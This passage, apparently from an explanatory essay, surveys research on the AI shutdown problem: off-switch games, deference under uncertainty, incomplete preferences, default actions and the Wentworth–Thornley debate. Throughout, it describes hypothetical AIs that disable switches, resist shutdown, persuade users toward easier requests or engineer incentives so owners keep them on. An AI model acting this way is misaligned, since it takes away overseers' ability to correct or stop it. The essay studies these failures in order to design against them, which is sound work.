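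This robot has no preferential gaps and gives no bonus to any default. It defers because it expects to learn something, so its deference depends on what it believes about the user. If it is certain what the user wants, it has no reason to defer to a user who sometimes makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a robot is sometimes right not to defer, and give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible about what the user wants, because it would then be of little use.

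Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assumed that the robot can learn about its objective only from the user's decision. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, consult those sources, and then decide what to do. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes from this that deference depends on where else the robot can get information, as well as on how well it judges its own uncertainty. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an AI that plays optimally sometimes avoids shutdown when it has information the human lacks, even though the human is perfectly rational and wants the same outcome. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can even make the AI defer less.

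### When the answer might be wrong

Neth asks what happens if the user sometimes gives the wrong answer, perhaps because the assistant mishears or people deceive themselves about what they want. In a second version of the hotel example, the assistant is more confident and thinks the booking is worth between -10 and 90.

| Possible value of the booking | Book at once | Ask, if answers are always right | Asking is better if the error rate is below |
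|---|---|---|---|
| -40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 30.8% |
| -10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |

The confident assistant books without asking if it thinks more than about one in eighty of the user's answers is wrong. At an error rate of 2%, asking is worth 39.7 and booking at once is worth 40. The assistant would still be willing to hear the answer if it were free to ignore it, but it would book regardless of what the user said. Deferring therefore differs from learning, because an agent that defers also gives up the option of ignoring the answer.

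The assistant reasons sensibly given its beliefs, but those beliefs could be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted to spare designers from specifying people's values exactly, but Neth points out that designers now have to give the AI sensible starting beliefs about those values, which may be just as hard. An AI with the wrong starting beliefs might carry out, without asking anybody, a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange (another of Russell's examples).

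Neth's other objection is that some agents may not want to learn. The theorem that free information never makes a decision worse assumes an expected-utility maximizer that is certain it will update its beliefs in the standard way. Agents with imprecise probabilities, like the agent with the oil ticket, can prefer not to find out. The off-switch game relies on the AI having a reason to ask, which an AI with imprecise probabilities might lack.

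### Uncertainty, gaps and strict priorities

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that a safe AI needs all three. With non-Archimedean utilities, one consideration can outweigh any amount of another, which violates the continuity condition of expected utility theory.

In their version of the game, a person first gives the robot a record of past choices, and the robot uses it to estimate what the person values. The robot then finds an option *x* that might improve on the status quo *o*. It can carry out *x*, keep *o*, or defer and let the person choose between them.

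The argument for uncertainty is close to the original one. If the robot has no uncertainty and the person makes mistakes, deferring is never the robot's best option. The three researchers first proved this for their version of the game in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025). They also simulated 1,000 cases in which a robot learned from 30 error-prone comparisons. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the person's utility never deferred. If asking itself reduces utility, a robot without uncertainty won't defer even to a person who makes no mistakes. A small reduction can stop an uncertain robot too. In the second hotel example, asking is worth only 0.5 more than booking, so the assistant would book if asking reduced utility by more than 0.5.

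The argument for incomplete preferences starts from people who can't rank their options but have to choose. Suppose the worker must say whether she prefers A or B, and weighs pay against free time slightly differently each time. She picks A whenever pay gets more than half the weight and B whenever it gets less, so she may reverse her choice from one day to the next, though she never does so between A and A+. A robot that assumes complete preferences treats the reversals as mistakes, and the more error-prone it thinks she is, the less reason it has to defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want people to be able to say that they can't compare two options. Developers who train chatbots on human judgments usually make people pick one of two answers.

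In this version of the game, the person keeps *o* unless *x* is better, so the person is the one who shows inertia. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the person follows this rule without error, deferring is never dominated, meaning that neither acting at once nor keeping the status quo is better than deferring.

But an undominated option is only permissible. Suppose the worker has job A, and the robot knows exactly how she scores every job. She gets job B if the robot accepts it for her, and keeps A if the robot asks her or does nothing. She can't rank the two jobs, so none of the robot's three options is dominated, and it may accept B without asking. Benavoli and colleagues write that a robot in this position takes no action because it can't compare its options, but this is a default they have to add to the theory, as Bewley did.

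They also state that a robot without uncertainty should never defer to a person who makes mistakes, even when preferences are incomplete. This isn't true for A and B if the robot rules out only dominated options. If the worker would pick each job half the time, asking her gives an average of 1.5 for pay and 2.5 for free time, and neither job scores higher on both. The claim holds under another criterion they consider, which permits an option only if at least one utility function ranks it highest. So whether incomplete preferences protect the person's right to decide depends on the rule the robot uses to act on them.

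For shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues give the robot a bonus for obeying the person's command, whether that is to shut down or to stay on. This is a status quo bonus in which the person's instruction is the status quo. Like other status quo bonuses, it must exceed anything the robot could gain by disobeying, and the possible gain grows with the number of tasks. An infinite bonus doesn't work, because every obedient option would then be worth infinity and the robot couldn't choose among them. Benavoli and colleagues therefore rank options by obedience first and compare them on the task only if they tie.

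This ranking has no gaps, so it is complete, but it is not continuous. Their design allows gaps in people's preferences, while Thornley's allows them in the AI's preferences about its own lifespan.

Strict priorities can also stop a robot from acting. Benavoli and colleagues note that a robot that put "do not kill" above everything might refuse to drive out for coffee, because any drive has some chance of killing someone. They expect fewer problems when the top priority is obeying a shutdown command, because the command is clear and people can prepare for its consequences. But a robot may be unsure whether it will receive the command. If it put maximising the probability of obeying first, it would never risk going out of radio range, however useful the work there was.

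Benavoli and colleagues reply to Neth that a robot can use ordinary probabilities to learn about incomplete preferences, that their model already allows people to make mistakes, and that people gain nothing by lying to a robot that serves them. They accept that how an AI should update its beliefs over time is an open problem. The first reply is fair, since a robot needn't have gaps in its own beliefs to recognize gaps in someone's preferences. The second reply largely concedes Neth's point, because they prove that whether an uncertain robot defers to an error-prone person depends on the particular numbers.

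### Preferences that hold only within a context

A robot that always obeys may still want to influence which command it gets. If staying on lets it do more of its task, it has a reason to talk people out of telling it to shut down. Benavoli and colleagues leave time out of their model, but they mention Thornley's point that an agent may give something up now to influence the shutdown button later.

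*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a general problem for any AI whose reward depends on the context, such as the user's latest instruction. Suppose an assistant averages 9 points for an easy request and 4 for a hard one. If it adds up its points over time, it gains 5 by persuading the user to make an easy request instead of a hard one. Its goals change with the instruction, but it still has a complete ranking of lives in which it receives different instructions.

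Zhi-Xuan and colleagues extend Thornley's proposal from lifespans to contexts. The AI would have complete preferences between lives in which the same contexts occur at the same times, and no preferences between lives in which the contexts differ. Shutdown is one kind of context, in which the AI gains nothing more. Like Thornley's AI, it would also need a condition such as Neutrality, so that it would not divert effort from its current task to getting an easier request. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale, and say it may be unnecessary if AI systems remain limited tools.

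They also want gaps in an AI's preferences so that it respects the gaps in people's own. An AI that had to rank every career might steer people into the ones it ranked highest before they had made up their minds.

### Four candidate defaults

When an AI has conflicting interpretations of what people want, it could keep the current state, do nothing, ask, or shut down. For example, a self-driving car on a motorway might be unable to tell whether its passenger wants to leave at the next exit.

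| Default | What the car does | When this goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the current state | Holds its lane and speed | Traffic ahead stops |
| Do nothing | Sends no steering or braking commands | The road bends |
| Ask | Asks the passenger | The passenger is asleep, or is a toddler |
| Shut down | Cuts its power | Another car is close behind |

The car has no harmless way to do nothing. When the passenger doesn't answer, pulling over is probably safer than any form of inaction, but it requires steering, braking and judgment. Benavoli and colleagues make a similar point about autopilots. Switching one off is safe if a qualified pilot can take over, but otherwise the system needs a fail-safe state. Somebody has to design that state in advance, and it may be very different from doing nothing.

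Researchers who study AI side effects have had to distinguish the current state from inaction. They wanted an AI to finish its task without disrupting anything else, so they penalized it for how far the world departed from a baseline. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind showed that if the baseline is the starting state, the AI has a reason to interfere with changes made by others. In one of their examples, it takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a diner from eating it. Such an AI behaves like the attached agent, which pays to keep its job when the employer is about to change it.

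Using inaction as the baseline removes this incentive but can create another. Suppose the AI earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the AI had done nothing, so after collecting the reward, it may put the vase back on the belt to bring the world closer to the baseline. One remedy is to compare each action with doing nothing from that moment on. The AI then has no reason to undo the rescue, but it must forecast to catch harm that appears only later. In a 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues tried rewarding the AI for keeping possible future tasks achievable. They still needed a baseline to stop the AI from interfering with other people.

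When an AI asks people to decide, it still chooses what to propose. Benavoli and colleagues compare several strategies for choosing proposals. One picks the proposal with the largest expected improvement, while another, which they call "corporate", picks the one the person is most likely to accept. The corporate strategy would pick a 90% chance of a gain of 1 over a 50% chance of a gain of 10. It leads to many more exchanges, which suits a company that charges for each one.

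The default should also depend on the consequences of waiting. If the assistant can reach the unemployed worker before her offers lapse, it should ask her, because she may have a view on which job to take. If it can't reach her, accepting either job is better than losing both, however her preferences are interpreted. Irreversible actions, such as changing the sky, need a stricter rule than accepting a job, which she could later leave.

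### Can the AI change the default?

Someone has to decide what counts as the default, and if the AI is inertial, that decision can determine whether it resists shutdown. The inertial agent from the shutdown example has no preference for installing a program that blocks shutdown, but it keeps one that is already running. The greater risk is that somebody else installs such a program, or that the agent creates a similar obstacle while pursuing another goal.

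An AI can also change people's decisions about shutdown without touching the button. A commenter on *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, an essay by John Wentworth, imagined an AI whose job is to make money for its owner. It persuades the government to pay a monthly stipend to everyone who runs a money-making AI. The owner is richer, as intended, but has a new reason to leave the AI on. Another commenter suggested looking inside the AI to see whether it had counted the lower chance of shutdown in the plan's favour. Even if researchers could do that reliably, the plan would still make the owner less willing to press the button.

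### Would the AI defend its first choice?

Wentworth raised a different worry about agents that follow Dynamic Strong Maximality, Petersen's rule for choosing among plans. When people turn the AI on, it might resolve its preference gap by picking a plan in which the button stays unpressed. It would then act as if it preferred that outcome, and might stop its operators from pressing the button. It could equally pick a plan in which someone presses the button, and make sure someone does.

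Petersen agreed that having both kinds of plan available at the start isn't enough to make an AI safe. The gaps in the AI's preferences leave it with no objection to a change in the odds of shutdown. The further conditions in Thornley's proposal have to prevent it from giving anything up to bring about such a change.

Thornley answers, in a comment on Wentworth's essay, that the AI already prefers not to resist, because resisting leaves it worse off at every length of life. Filling gaps in the AI's preferences can create new preferences, but it can't reverse existing ones. A plan that includes guarding the button is worse than the same plan without the guarding, so the AI rules it out before choosing.

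An AI with no preference between a short life with 1 paperclip and a long life with 2 might come to prefer the long life, and then resist shutdown to get it. Thornley thinks this could happen only if the AI first faced a choice between those two lives for certain, and later a choice in which either option might lead to a short or a long life. The AI would have to give some outcomes zero probability and later come to think them possible, which an agent that updates its beliefs in the standard way never does.

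This is a good answer when resisting makes the AI worse off at every length. It doesn't cover the earlier case in which an AI that resists and survives expects to make 10 paperclips, because Neutrality doesn't rule out a plan to resist there. If the AI adopted such a plan and kept to it, Wentworth's worry would apply.

Much then depends on how the AI breaks ties. Thornley mentions two possible rules, choosing at random and sticking with an option the AI already has "in hand". Under the second rule, a plan the AI picked earlier could become the default, and the AI would keep to it even after its operators changed their minds. Designers could avoid this by making the operators' latest instruction the default instead.
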